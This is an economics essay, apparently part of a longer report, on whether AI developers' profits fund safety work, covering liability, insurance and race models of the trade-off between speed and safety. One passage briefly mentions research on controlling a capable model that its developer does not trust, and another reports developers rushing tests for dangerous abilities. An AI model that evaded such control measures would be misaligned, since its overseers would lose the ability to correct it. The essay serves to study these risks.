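Customers gain whenever a service is worth more to them than its price. Economists call this gain consumer surplus and usually reserve "rent" for the seller's side, but both come out of the same total. Graylin describes a study he co-wrote of 51 successful corporate AI projects. Where AI agents worked alone and passed only difficult cases to people, productivity rose by a median of 71 percent, compared with 30 percent where people had to approve the agents' work. With a 71 percent rise, work that used to cost $100 in wages costs about $58. The company keeps the other $42, minus its AI bill and the cost of reorganising, until competitors do the same and force prices down. The study covered only successes, so the typical gain is smaller. Customers who buy freely must expect to benefit, but the size of their benefit is a guess.

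Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, costs customers about 40 percent less per task than the model before it, and that it made such cuts "while preserving our margins". If its percentage margin is unchanged, Anthropic earns 40 percent less gross profit on each task, and customers would have to buy two thirds more tasks to make up the difference. The Irish Times asks whether such cuts are fuelling a boom or starting a ruinous price war. In the first half of the year, 83 percent of Anthropic's revenue depended on how much customers used, so a price war would show up in its accounts within a quarter or two.

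## Which safety work the market pays for

Developers could fund safety work from their margins, but they would do some of it even on thin margins because customers demand it. A bank, for example, will not use a model to assess loans if it keeps inventing facts about applicants. Other safety work protects people who never deal with the developer and pay it nothing. Whether safety work needs rents therefore depends on who benefits from it.

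### Customers, competitors and strangers

Customers gain from reliability. Models sometimes hallucinate, presenting invented claims as fact, and this slows their adoption in high-stakes work such as core banking. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects the firm that solves this problem to gain a substantial advantage. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, which matters more for the article's insurance proposals than for this point.

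Even reliability research has a fixed cost. Suppose a project costs $100 million and makes customers willing to pay one cent more per task. A developer that serves 20 billion tasks would collect an extra $200 million, so it would fund the project. If four developers each served 5 billion tasks, each would collect an extra $50 million, and none would fund the project alone.

Safety work that protects the whole industry's reputation also benefits competitors. Trout warns of an "AI Three Mile Island", after the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power station. Suppose a disaster at any developer would cost the industry $50 billion in lost business, and one developer could make it 10 percentage points less likely by spending $2 billion. This would save the industry $5 billion on average. A developer with a fifth of the market would not pay for it, because its share of the savings would be only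 $1 billion, but one with 60 percent would, because its share would be $3 billion.

Free riding means benefiting from something while leaving others to pay for it. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), it leads to too little spending on safety even when everyone recognises the shared benefit. A more concentrated market reduces this problem, because a larger developer recovers more of what it spends.

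AI can harm people who are neither customers nor competitors of the companies that make it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The price of the system does not reflect the harm to the victims. Economists call such harm an externality because it falls on people outside the sale. Companies have less reason to prevent harm when it is spread over many people, arrives late or is hard to trace to its source.

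Concentration does not solve the underfunding of safety work that mostly protects outsiders. Suppose a disaster would cost the industry $50 billion and everyone else $1 trillion, and a $500 million research programme would make it 0.1 percentage points less likely. The programme would spare outsiders $1 billion of harm on average but save the industry only $50 million. Even a company that owned the whole market would lose money by funding it.

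*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes protection against AI disasters as a public good, because the benefits reach many people while the costs fall on the companies that must slow development, limit how customers use their models or maintain spare capacity for emergencies.

### Competing on ordinary safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the safety that customers pay for. One developer supplies a model to several competing clients, such as travel agencies that use it in their chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine, but the developer loses nothing directly.

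The developer moves first and decides how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each agency over the fee for using the model. Each agency decides how much further training to do with its own data, and finally how much to sell. The agency's safety level is

k + n^ρ

where k is the amount of safety data the agency collects and n is the amount the developer collects. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the developer's data fits each agency's work less well. Accidents become rarer as the safety level rises, but each further improvement is smaller than the last.

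An agency that has fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take business from the others. Its own gain from cutting accident costs is larger than the industry's gain by a factor of

(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

where m is the number of agencies and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their services are. With four agencies and γ at 0.5, the factor is 2. Suppose an improvement costs one agency $1.5 million and raises its profit by $2 million, of which $1 million comes out of its rivals' profits. The agency will make the improvement, although the industry as a whole loses $0.5 million.

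Agencies therefore invest more in safety than would maximise industry profit. If doubling the safety data halves accident costs, the four agencies choose a safety level about 41 percent above the most profitable one for the industry. Counting customers' gains from cheaper services as well as profit, the best level is 50 percent above the most profitable one, so the agencies invest slightly too little. They would exceed even that level if their services were similar enough, for example with γ at 0.8. Neither benchmark directly counts the harm that accidents do to customers, which would justify more safety.

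The developer's safety training helps every agency, but the developer earns money from it only by charging higher fees, and bargaining gives it only part of the gain. Suppose there are 20 agencies, the developer and the agencies have equal bargaining power, and the fee is a flat subscription. A batch of data costs the same whoever collects it, and ρ is 0.5, so 100 batches from the developer are worth as much to each agency as 10 of its own. Industry profit would be highest if the developer collected 100 batches. Because it keeps only half of the gain, it collects 25, which are worth 5 to each agency. If the agencies want a safety level above 10, each makes up the difference by collecting 5 more batches. Together they collect 100 batches to replace the 75 that the developer left out, so the industry pays for 25 extra batches without making the chatbots any safer.

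The agencies would be better off paying the developer to do more, but each negotiates its own fee after the developer has trained the model. In Tsoy's model, a developer with more bargaining power keeps more of the gain and trains at least as much, so market power can increase safety spending. A flat subscription also gives the developer more reason to invest than a price per token, because token prices discourage the agencies from using the model and leave less profit to share.

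Competition among the agencies can also reduce safety. As their number grows, each agency sells less and gains less from preventing accidents, but the developer gains more from training that serves them all.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and considers only errors that become predictably rarer with more training data. The main model also includes only one developer, so it does not show what happens when developers compete on safety.

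### When a weak rule makes products less safe

In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum safety standard for the agencies' chatbots never lowers safety, though a very strict one could lead agencies not to use AI at all. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) found that a weak minimum standard can make products less safe.

In their model, a developer and a specialist company that adapts the developer's AI for a particular use first agree how to divide the revenue. The developer then raises safety, and the specialist can raise it further. In the simplest version, revenue in millions of dollars equals the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table assumes they split the revenue evenly.

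| Legal minimum | Safety added by developer | Safety added by specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the specialist's product | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 for the developer's model and 1.00 for the specialist's product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a law, each company adds safety until another unit costs as much as its half of the extra revenue, and together they reach 0.50. A legal minimum of 0.40 for the specialist's product lowers safety to 0.40. The specialist must meet the minimum alone or leave the market, so the developer can contribute nothing. The specialist still makes a small profit at 0.40, so it complies but adds no more. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and a lower minimum has no effect.

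Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any division of revenue that gives each company a share, some weak minimum backfires in this way. The range of harmful minimums widens as the developer's share grows, so a developer with more bargaining power can do more damage under a badly set minimum. In Tsoy's model, by contrast, a developer with more bargaining power does at least as much safety training.

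Legal minimums for both companies can make both richer and the product safer. Without a law, the companies could agree to add 0.50 each, but once the developer had done so, the specialist would gain by adding only 0.25. The law makes the agreement credible, which may explain why some companies ask for regulation.

Tsoy attributes the different result to the squared costs and the lack of direct modelling of competition and bargaining among clients. The order of events also matters. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the developer's share is fixed before anyone invests, so it keeps half of the revenue even if it leaves all the safety work to the specialist. Tsoy's agencies negotiate after they have seen the model, and pay less for one that needs more work. They also buy safety data at a constant price and top it up to the same level whatever the developer has done, so a minimum below that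 level has no effect.

Businesses that buy access to a finished AI model by the token are closer to Tsoy's agencies, while a long partnership with an agreed revenue share is closer to the other economic model. A regulator who cannot tell which arrangement is typical would be safer setting safety minimums for both the developer and its clients. Safer products earn more money in both economic models, so neither covers harm to third parties.

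### Why competition neglects rare disasters

Trout sorts accidents by whether they harm customers or outsiders, and by whether they are small and frequent or large and rare. Competition should push developers to prevent frequent accidents that harm customers, because customers notice them and can leave. Competition protects much less against disasters that cause more than $100 million of damage at once. A developer may neglect a precaution for years without any visible accident, so customers cannot see that a more careful rival deserves a higher price. Managers also have little reason to spend this year's money on preventing a disaster that is unlikely to happen before they change jobs.

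Developers have refined reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, because it makes models more useful as well as less harmful. Preventing disasters may require more exploratory research, such as finding ways to control a capable model that its developer does not trust, or to prove that a system will stay within set limits. Developers must pay for this research before they know whether it will work, and rivals can use published findings for free. A developer that kept its findings secret would get more of the benefit, but the public would lose any protection that rivals could have added by using them.

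Trout cites a survey in which about 70 percent of machine learning researchers said the field should give safety research more or much more priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the question included biased AI decisions among its examples, and Trout infers that developers particularly neglect catastrophic risks. This inference is weak because the survey measured opinions, and respondents may just care less about bias. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found no direct studies of safety investment in the AI market and relied on economic theory and evidence from other industries.

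That evidence is mixed. One study found that companies in more concentrated industries did more to control pollution, which also harms outsiders, but later work contradicted this. Trout considers the research too sparse for confident conclusions.

### Making developers pay for harm

Liability law can require developers to compensate strangers harmed by their AI. If courts always identified the responsible company and made it pay in full, the $500 million research programme would save the industry over $1 billion on average, and a company that owned the whole market would fund it. Bengio and colleagues doubt that existing law will work this reliably. Victims may be unable to trace harm to a particular design choice, and the developer, the company that built the application and the company that used it may share responsibility.

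A company also cannot pay more in damages than it is worth. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the owners can lose at most $100 billion, so their expected loss is $100 million a year. They would pay up to $50 million a year to halve the risk, although halving it would be worth $500 million a year to society. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, and Trout reports strong evidence of this effect in cases of environmental damage.

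Expected rents can therefore encourage caution before the company has earned them. If investors value the same developer at $2 trillion, the owners have enough at stake to take the whole $1 trillion of damage into account. But much of that value could disappear when the disaster happens, just as the company needs to sell shares to pay its victims. The effect also depends on what the owners fear most. In a model that Trout describes, companies that mainly fear bankruptcy from an accident can take more care than would be efficient, while those that mainly fear going out of business for lack of profit take too little. Trout thinks many AI startups worry most about falling behind rivals, a fear that is central to models of races between developers.

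When Trout wrote in 2025, a $20 billion claim could plausibly have bankrupted Anthropic, which investors valued at about $60 billion. Anthropic is now valued at around $2 trillion, so a claim of that size is much less likely to bankrupt it. Even then, Trout thought that judgment-proofness, a company's inability to pay the damages it owes, was not the industry's main problem. He doubted that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to hold even $80 billion in cash to cover accidents.

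Trout prefers compulsory insurance against catastrophes. A premium that reflects the risk makes a developer pay every year for a disaster that may never happen, which gives it an immediate reason to take precautions. Insurers do not mind which developer wins the market, so they can fund research that benefits all developers. American car insurers already fund an institute that tests the safety of competing manufacturers' cars. Existing policies generally exclude the failure of critical infrastructure and limit the payment for each claim, so Trout proposes a specialised insurer for the few large developers, possibly one that its customers own jointly.

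The proposal has serious limits. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company, a small part of a trillion-dollar disaster. Insurance can also make companies less careful, since someone else pays for the damage. Insurers in other industries have set premiums too low to win customers, and because insurers have little experience of AI disasters, they could easily charge a careful developer and a reckless one about the same. No insurer could usefully cover human extinction, although precautions against smaller disasters might also make it less likely.

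### Which safety work needs a rent

Developers need a quasi-rent to recover what they have already spent on research that makes products reliable, but they do not need a lasting monopoly rent. Market power may increase this work, as in Tsoy's model, but customers would pay for much of it anyway.

Work that protects the industry's reputation needs a funder with a large enough stake in the whole industry, such as a dominant developer or an insurer that covers all the leading developers. Competitors could also agree to share the cost, so high profits are not essential here either.

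Rents are most clearly needed to fund private research against catastrophes that mostly harm strangers. Without effective liability, a developer that only breaks even cannot pay for this research for long unless investors or donors accept the loss. A developer with an economic profit of $5 billion a year could afford the $500 million programme, but funding it would leave its owners $450 million worse off, even if the developer had the whole market.

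## Competition and the choice between speed and safety

Holding back an AI model can cost a developer far more than funding a research programme, because customers and investors may move to a rival. Economists study the choice between speed and safety with models of races, in which several firms compete for a prize and each can go faster by taking less care. The prize is the extra profit from commercial leadership.

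### Why more rivals mean less caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety level, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

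Suppose no team knows its own skill or anyone else's. A team that lowers its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/µ, however many rivals it has. Beating an equally careful rival is worth s × e to the team. The cut also makes its own AI more dangerous, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in n when n equal teams compete. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

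s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the team is completely safe. With µ and e both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the probability of disaster rises to 80 percent. Teams are less cautious when they have more rivals because a team's carelessness matters only if it wins, which is now less likely, while cutting corners helps it as much as before.

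In commercial terms, enmity (e) can represent the fraction of the winner's value that a developer forgoes if a rival wins. Suppose a developer would be worth $100 billion if it won, $60 billion if a rival won, and nothing after a disaster. Then e is 0.4, and with three developers and µ at 1 the probability of disaster is 17 percent. If the winner's value rises to $300 billion and the loser's stays at $60 billion, e becomes 0.8 and the probability rises to 58 percent. If the loser's value also triples, to $180 billion, e returns to 0.4 and the probability to 17 percent. In this model, larger profits don't raise the probability of disaster as long as the losers' value grows in proportion.

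More rivals can also make the race safer. If each team knows only its own skill, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. With e at 0.5 and µ at 6, so that skill matters much more than carelessness, the probability of disaster falls from about 2 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. With µ at 1, the probability rises from 56 percent with two teams to 72 percent with five.

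Armstrong and his colleagues found that the race is safest when no team knows any team's skill, including its own. A later analysis, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, finds that openness can also reduce the danger, because rivals that discover they are far apart in skill compete less. Rivals that discover they are close, however, cut corners on safety.

### Racing at an expected loss

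Developers draw on the same compute and staff for speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their resources between the two. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, while putting more into safety makes a disaster less likely but delays AGI's arrival. In their model, if more firms share a fixed pool of resources, the industry as a whole puts more of the pool into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

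In their model, each firm expects to gain when somebody achieves AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level, but above that level each expects to lose and races anyway. In an invented example, the winner gains $300 billion if there is no disaster, and a disaster, which has a 30 percent chance of happening whoever wins, costs every firm $200 billion. With three equal firms, the chance at the prize is worth $70 billion to each and the expected loss from disaster is $60 billion, so each expects to gain $10 billion. With four firms, the chance at the prize is worth $52.5 billion, so each expects to lose $7.5 billion. Dropping out would be worse, because the firm would give up its chance at the prize and still expect to lose $60 billion if the others carried on.

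Wioletta Dziuda of the University of Chicago's Harris policy school says such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026). This could explain why the heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending billions to move faster, and why some of them ask for regulation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which firms rush to deploy at an expected loss. It also finds that well-designed legal liability could deter firms from doing so, even when the worst outcome is extinction.

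In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources also lower the risk of disaster when AGI arrives if there are fewer firms than the critical number, but raise it if there are more. Dziuda explains that firms with few rivals can use extra resources to pursue both safety and capability. That alone doesn't account for the reversal, which probably depends on what a firm gains by winning now instead of letting the race continue.

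In the invented example, a firm that wins at once expects $150 billion, which is 70 percent of the prize, less $60 billion. A firm still in the race has a position worth its average outcome, discounted because that outcome is in the future. In this example, discounting removes half the value at first, but only a third once all firms have twice the resources and AGI is closer. The table shows the results in billions of dollars.

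| | Two firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|
| Average outcome for each firm | 45 | −7.5 |
| Value of staying in the race, original resources | 22.5 | −3.75 |
| Value of staying in the race, double resources | 30 | −5 |
| Gain from winning at once, original resources | 127.5 | 153.75 |
| Gain from winning at once, double resources | 120 | 155 |

When two firms compete, extra resources bring a good outcome nearer, so each firm has less reason to rush. When four compete, the expected outcome is a loss, and bringing it nearer makes grabbing the prize slightly more attractive. Dziuda concludes that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. This is a reason to let a few developers grow rich, but it treats the prize as fixed. In practice, investors supply the resources because they expect the prize, and a larger prize encourages speed.

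Economists disagree about how the number of rivals affects safety. Polborn (2025), in *Competitively Irresponsible*, found that the danger comes from having at least two competitors, but that adding more makes everyone less reckless. In that model, all competitors choose the same level of activity, and the most reckless one determines which levels can last.

### The price of a month's delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the danger for a developer to accept it. The model covers a period in which AI speeds up its own development, from when AI systems can automate the engineering of new models until they surpass human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses, once, how much of its compute to use for making its models more capable. When a developer moves more slowly, safety knowledge has more time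 to build up.

A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys the value of all of them. If none happens, every developer is worth an amount B, and one of them also wins a prize Π for commercial leadership. Gan measures danger as hazard, a rate that adds up over time, so that a total hazard of H means a catastrophe probability of 1 − exp(−H). The condition uses five quantities:

- N is the number of developers.
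- r is the monthly discount rate, the cost of receiving money a month later.
- κ measures how strongly a month's lead improves a developer's odds of winning the prize.
- π is the prize as a share of the industry's total value, Π / (Π + NB).
- V is the hazard that a month's delay would remove if every developer delayed.

Suppose that all developers are level and one of them considers arriving a month later. Gan attributes one Nth of the total danger to each developer, so the delay removes V/N of hazard. It costs the developer r in discounting. It also reduces its chance of the prize, which is 1/N, by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). Multiplying that by Π and dividing by the developer's expected value, Π/N + B, gives the loss as a fraction of its value, κ(N − 1)π/N. The developer accepts the delay if

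V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

and multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's condition:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The term Nr is larger than r because each developer ignores the danger it creates for its rivals. The other term is the value of taking the prize from them.

In Gan's main scenario, r is 0.25 percent a month, κ is 0.075 and the prize is three times B. With this κ, a year's lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. With two developers, π is 0.6 and the threshold is 2 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 1 × 0.6 = 5 percent. With three, π is 0.5 and the threshold is 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25 percent. If the total hazard would otherwise give a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, subtracting 0.0825 from it lowers the chance to about 73 percent. Each of the three developers would turn down any delay that reduced the hazard by less than this.

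A common rule that binds all developers to the same pace has a threshold of only r, or 0.25 percent. Under the rule, all developers arrive together, so none loses ground in the contest for the prize, and they jointly take into account all the danger they create. With three developers, the threshold without a rule is 33 times as high.

### More rivals and larger prizes

Gan converts these thresholds into speeds using a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed the period takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan then sets κ so that three competing developers put half their compute into capability research. The speed of the three-developer race is therefore an assumption, and only the comparisons with it are results.

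| Case | Threshold, percent a month | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three developers, speed does not affect the prize | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two developers, prize of 3B | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers, prize of B | 4.5 | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
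| Three developers, prize of 3B | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, prize of 9B | 12.0 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Four developers, prize of 3B | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The research shares look extreme partly because compute in the model doubles every six months. A developer that cuts its research share from 50 to 25 percent delays its arrival by only about four months, because it reaches each later stage with more compute. A long delay requires cutting research almost to nothing.

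In the model, expected rents determine the prize for leading the market. Suppose each developer would be worth $1 trillion whoever led. Raising the leader's prize from $1 trillion to $3 trillion increases the chance of catastrophe from 49 to 75 percent. But if the value that every developer keeps also rises to $3 trillion, the chance falls back to 49 percent, because the threshold depends on the ratio of the prize to that value. Profits therefore speed up the race if they go only to the leader, but slow it down if every surviving developer can count on them. Anthropic's $2 trillion valuation includes both kinds of profit, and the share price doesn't show how much of each.

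Gan's estimate of how much the prize contributes to the danger depends on the order of the calculation. Making the prize independent of speed first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each developer count all the danger it creates, the prize accounts for only 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two estimates is 65 percent.

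The prize matters less if AI is less dangerous. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the three-developer threshold falls to 1.7 percent a month, and the common rule reduces the chance to about 4 percent. The prize then accounts for 44 percent of the gap on average. If the chance at full speed is below about 12 percent, discounting and the danger that developers impose on one another would be enough to produce the assumed speed without any prize. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the danger is 5 to 10 percent, though the researchers were not asked about a full-speed race of this kind.

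Gan fixes the share of compute spent on safety research at 5 percent, so the model shows how a prize affects speed but not whether a richer developer would put more into safety. When Gan imposes a 25 percent safety share on every developer, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. The developers offset some of the added protection by going faster, raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent.

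Gan's inputs are illustrative, not estimates. The payoffs leave out revenue earned along the way and any harm to people other than the developers. Gan also assumes that an extra developer doesn't add to the total danger at a given speed. If each new developer instead brings its own danger, developers may slow down somewhat as their number grows beyond three, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five developers.

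A developer that slows down alone achieves little in this model. If one of the three adopts the pace of the common rule, the others cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this reduction is about a quarter of what a common rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues are more hopeful, because in their model a credible promise by one firm to go slowly leads its competitors to slow down too. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 covers safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so it leaves the developers' thresholds unchanged.

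According to Gan, publishing every research finding immediately would slow the race as much as a common rule, because nobody could get ahead. But it would also remove the prize that persuades investors to pay for the research, an effect that Gan's model omits, and it would give the findings to foreign rivals.

### When two firms hold back

In Gan's model, developers set their speed once, but real developers can watch one another and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a fixed maximum. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than that maximum. There is no danger while the leading firm's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, the firms risk a disaster that would end both their profits, and the risk generally grows as the AI gets further ahead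 of safety research. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

The firms can restrain each other without a formal agreement. While they are level, they advance together at the speed of safety research. If one breaks away, the other races until it has caught up. The firm that broke away earns more for a while, but it risks disaster and its rival catches up. If the danger is low, these consequences don't deter the firms, and both always race. If the danger is high, racing is not a stable outcome. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

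Suppose profits grow by 20 percent a year while both firms race, and safety research moves at half the maximum speed. If the firms keep pace with safety research, their profits grow by 10 percent a year. Both firms do better if both race, unless racing carries a hazard of disaster above about 10 percent a year. Even above that level, one firm might gain by racing while the other held back.

Gan's main scenario has an average hazard of about 90 percent a year. At that hazard, two of Fudenberg and Koh's firms would both be better off holding back unless racing raised profits far faster than in this example, yet Gan's developers race at full speed. Much of the difference comes from the ability to respond to rivals, so developers need to see what those rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm can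 build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

Firms that care more about distant profits are also more likely to hold back, which suggests that a secure, well-financed developer could be more patient than one that has to impress investors every few months. Faster safety research also makes restraint more likely, but firms may still race even if safety research advances almost as fast as capability. The model includes only two firms, so it doesn't capture the difficulty of coordinating four or five developers. It also doesn't cover whether competitors may lawfully arrange such restraint.

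### Releasing early, or letting a rival go first

A developer can also compete by releasing a finished model before testing it properly. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that each have a new AI system that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its system now or test it first, though testing gives only imperfect evidence of safety. An early release shows whether the system is safe, and the first firm to release keeps a larger share of the market.

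An invented example shows how this can cause a rush to release. Two firms would each make $50 million if both tested first. Releasing untested costs a firm $10 million in expected harm, but a firm that does it alone takes $15 million of business from its rival, so it makes $55 million and the rival makes $35 million. If both release early, each makes $40 million. Each firm does better by releasing early whatever the other does, so both do, and each ends up $10 million worse off than if both had tested. In other cases, releasing early is more profitable only if the rival does it too, and the firms rush because each fears losing business to the other. A rush becomes more likely as the advantage of being first grows, so profits that depend on being first again discourage caution.

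Competition can also delay a release too long. If the two systems are very similar, one firm's release shows whether the other's system is safe. Each firm may then wait for its rival to take the risk, even when both would profit from releasing now and finding out. As the chance that the systems are unsafe rises, the firms go from releasing too early to waiting for each other, and then to releasing nothing yet because that is best for them jointly.

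The similarity of today's AI systems can encourage firms to wait or to rush, depending on how good testing is. When tests reveal more than a rival's release would, similarity makes a rush more likely, because a firm that expects both systems to be safe has more to gain by entering first. The model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system and stop the harm. That is reasonable for a system that gives bad legal advice, but not for one that causes an irreversible disaster, or for an open model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

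### People playing a race

Most of this work is theoretical, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Against a Safe opponent, a player earned 2.4 points for choosing Unsafe and 1 for choosing Safe. Against an Unsafe opponent, a player earned 2 points for choosing Unsafe and 0.6 for choosing Safe.

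The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them. A winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned. The risk equalled the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

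Over nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. Two who always choose Unsafe would earn 68 each without setbacks, but setbacks reduce their average to about 61 when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 27 at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent. In the two riskier versions, both players therefore do much worse than if they had both chosen Safe. But a player who always chooses Safe against an opponent who always chooses Unsafe earns only about 5 points, so even at 90 percent, Safe is no better than Unsafe against such an opponent.

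The researchers registered two predictions before the experiment: that players would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that players who were more willing to take risks in a separate test would choose it more often. The data supported neither. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was that players copied each other. For players who were level with their opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. This fits the view that firms hold back only as long as their rivals do.

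The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but this result was barely significant and disappeared when the analysis excluded players' first moves. After a player chose Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated association was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers describe all these patterns as exploratory associations, not proof of cause.

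The experiment provides little evidence about how the size of the prize affects the choice between speed and safety, because every pair competed for the same 100 points. The researchers also did not vary the number of rivals. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. The participants, 44 percent of whom came from South Africa, played for small sums, so their situation was very different from that of a board deciding whether to delay a model worth billions.

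In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) ran the same race with language models instead of people and added versions with three to five players. Unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed between models. Some models could recite the rules but still lost track of the state of the race, so their choices are poor evidence about how companies would act.

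### Competing on safety

The race models assume that caution slows a firm down. But customers value some of that caution, so rivals may compete to be safer, as the client businesses do in Tsoy's model. Trout points out that spending on the safety customers value is hard to separate from spending on product quality.

A developer has less reason to invest in safety when its customers are locked in. Suppose a developer earns a margin of $2 billion a year and has a 10 percent chance of a damaging failure that a $30 million precaution would prevent. If customers can switch easily and 30 percent would leave after a failure, the expected loss over a year is $60 million, so the developer buys the precaution. If customers are locked in and only 3 percent would leave, the expected loss is $6 million, so it does not. A monopolist might also prefer what Hicks called a quiet life and not look for the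 fault at all.

A lone developer may also release a model at the wrong time. Choi and his colleagues find that a monopolist's timing matches society's interest only if the ratio of the harm outsiders bear to the harm the monopolist pays for equals the ratio of its customers' gain to its profit. Suppose a safe system would bring a monopolist $4 billion and its customers $8 billion, and an unsafe one would cost the monopolist $10 billion and everyone else $20 billion. Both ratios are 2, so the monopolist's interest and society's coincide. If everyone else would instead lose $90 billion and the system has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, the monopolist still expects to gain $1.2 billion by releasing it without further testing, while society as a whole expects to lose $10.4 billion.

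Competition does less to prevent rare disasters, and Trout points to a growing number of reports that leading developers have rushed their tests for dangerous abilities. A monopolist would have no rival to beat, so the threshold in Gan's formula falls to r, the same as under a common rule. This assumes that the monopolist considers the danger and has as much to lose from it as the whole industry would.

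How easily customers can switch developers matters to both sides of the argument. In Gan's model, κ is low when customers can switch to a better model that arrives later, because an early lead then does less to determine who wins. Halving κ slows three developers as much as cutting the prize from 3B to B, and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 percent. Easy switching also means that a developer loses customers when it visibly fails. A market with few developers and loyal customers could therefore be more dangerous than its small number of rivals suggests, since an early lead would be worth racing for and the winner could then be careless without losing many customers. Nobody has measured κ for frontier AI, and the switching data that Demirer and colleagues collected are too ambiguous to use as a substitute.

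## What developers spend on safety, and whether profits explain it

Race models show how a large prize can make developers hurry. People who defend large profits as a source of safety reply that the same money pays for caution, and their argument has five premises:

- Developers earn economic rents, or investors expect them to.
- Developers can spend some of that money on safety without losing their position in the market.
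- They choose to spend it that way.
- The spending is additional, meaning that it would not have happened without the rents.
- The results reach other people, including rival developers and the public.

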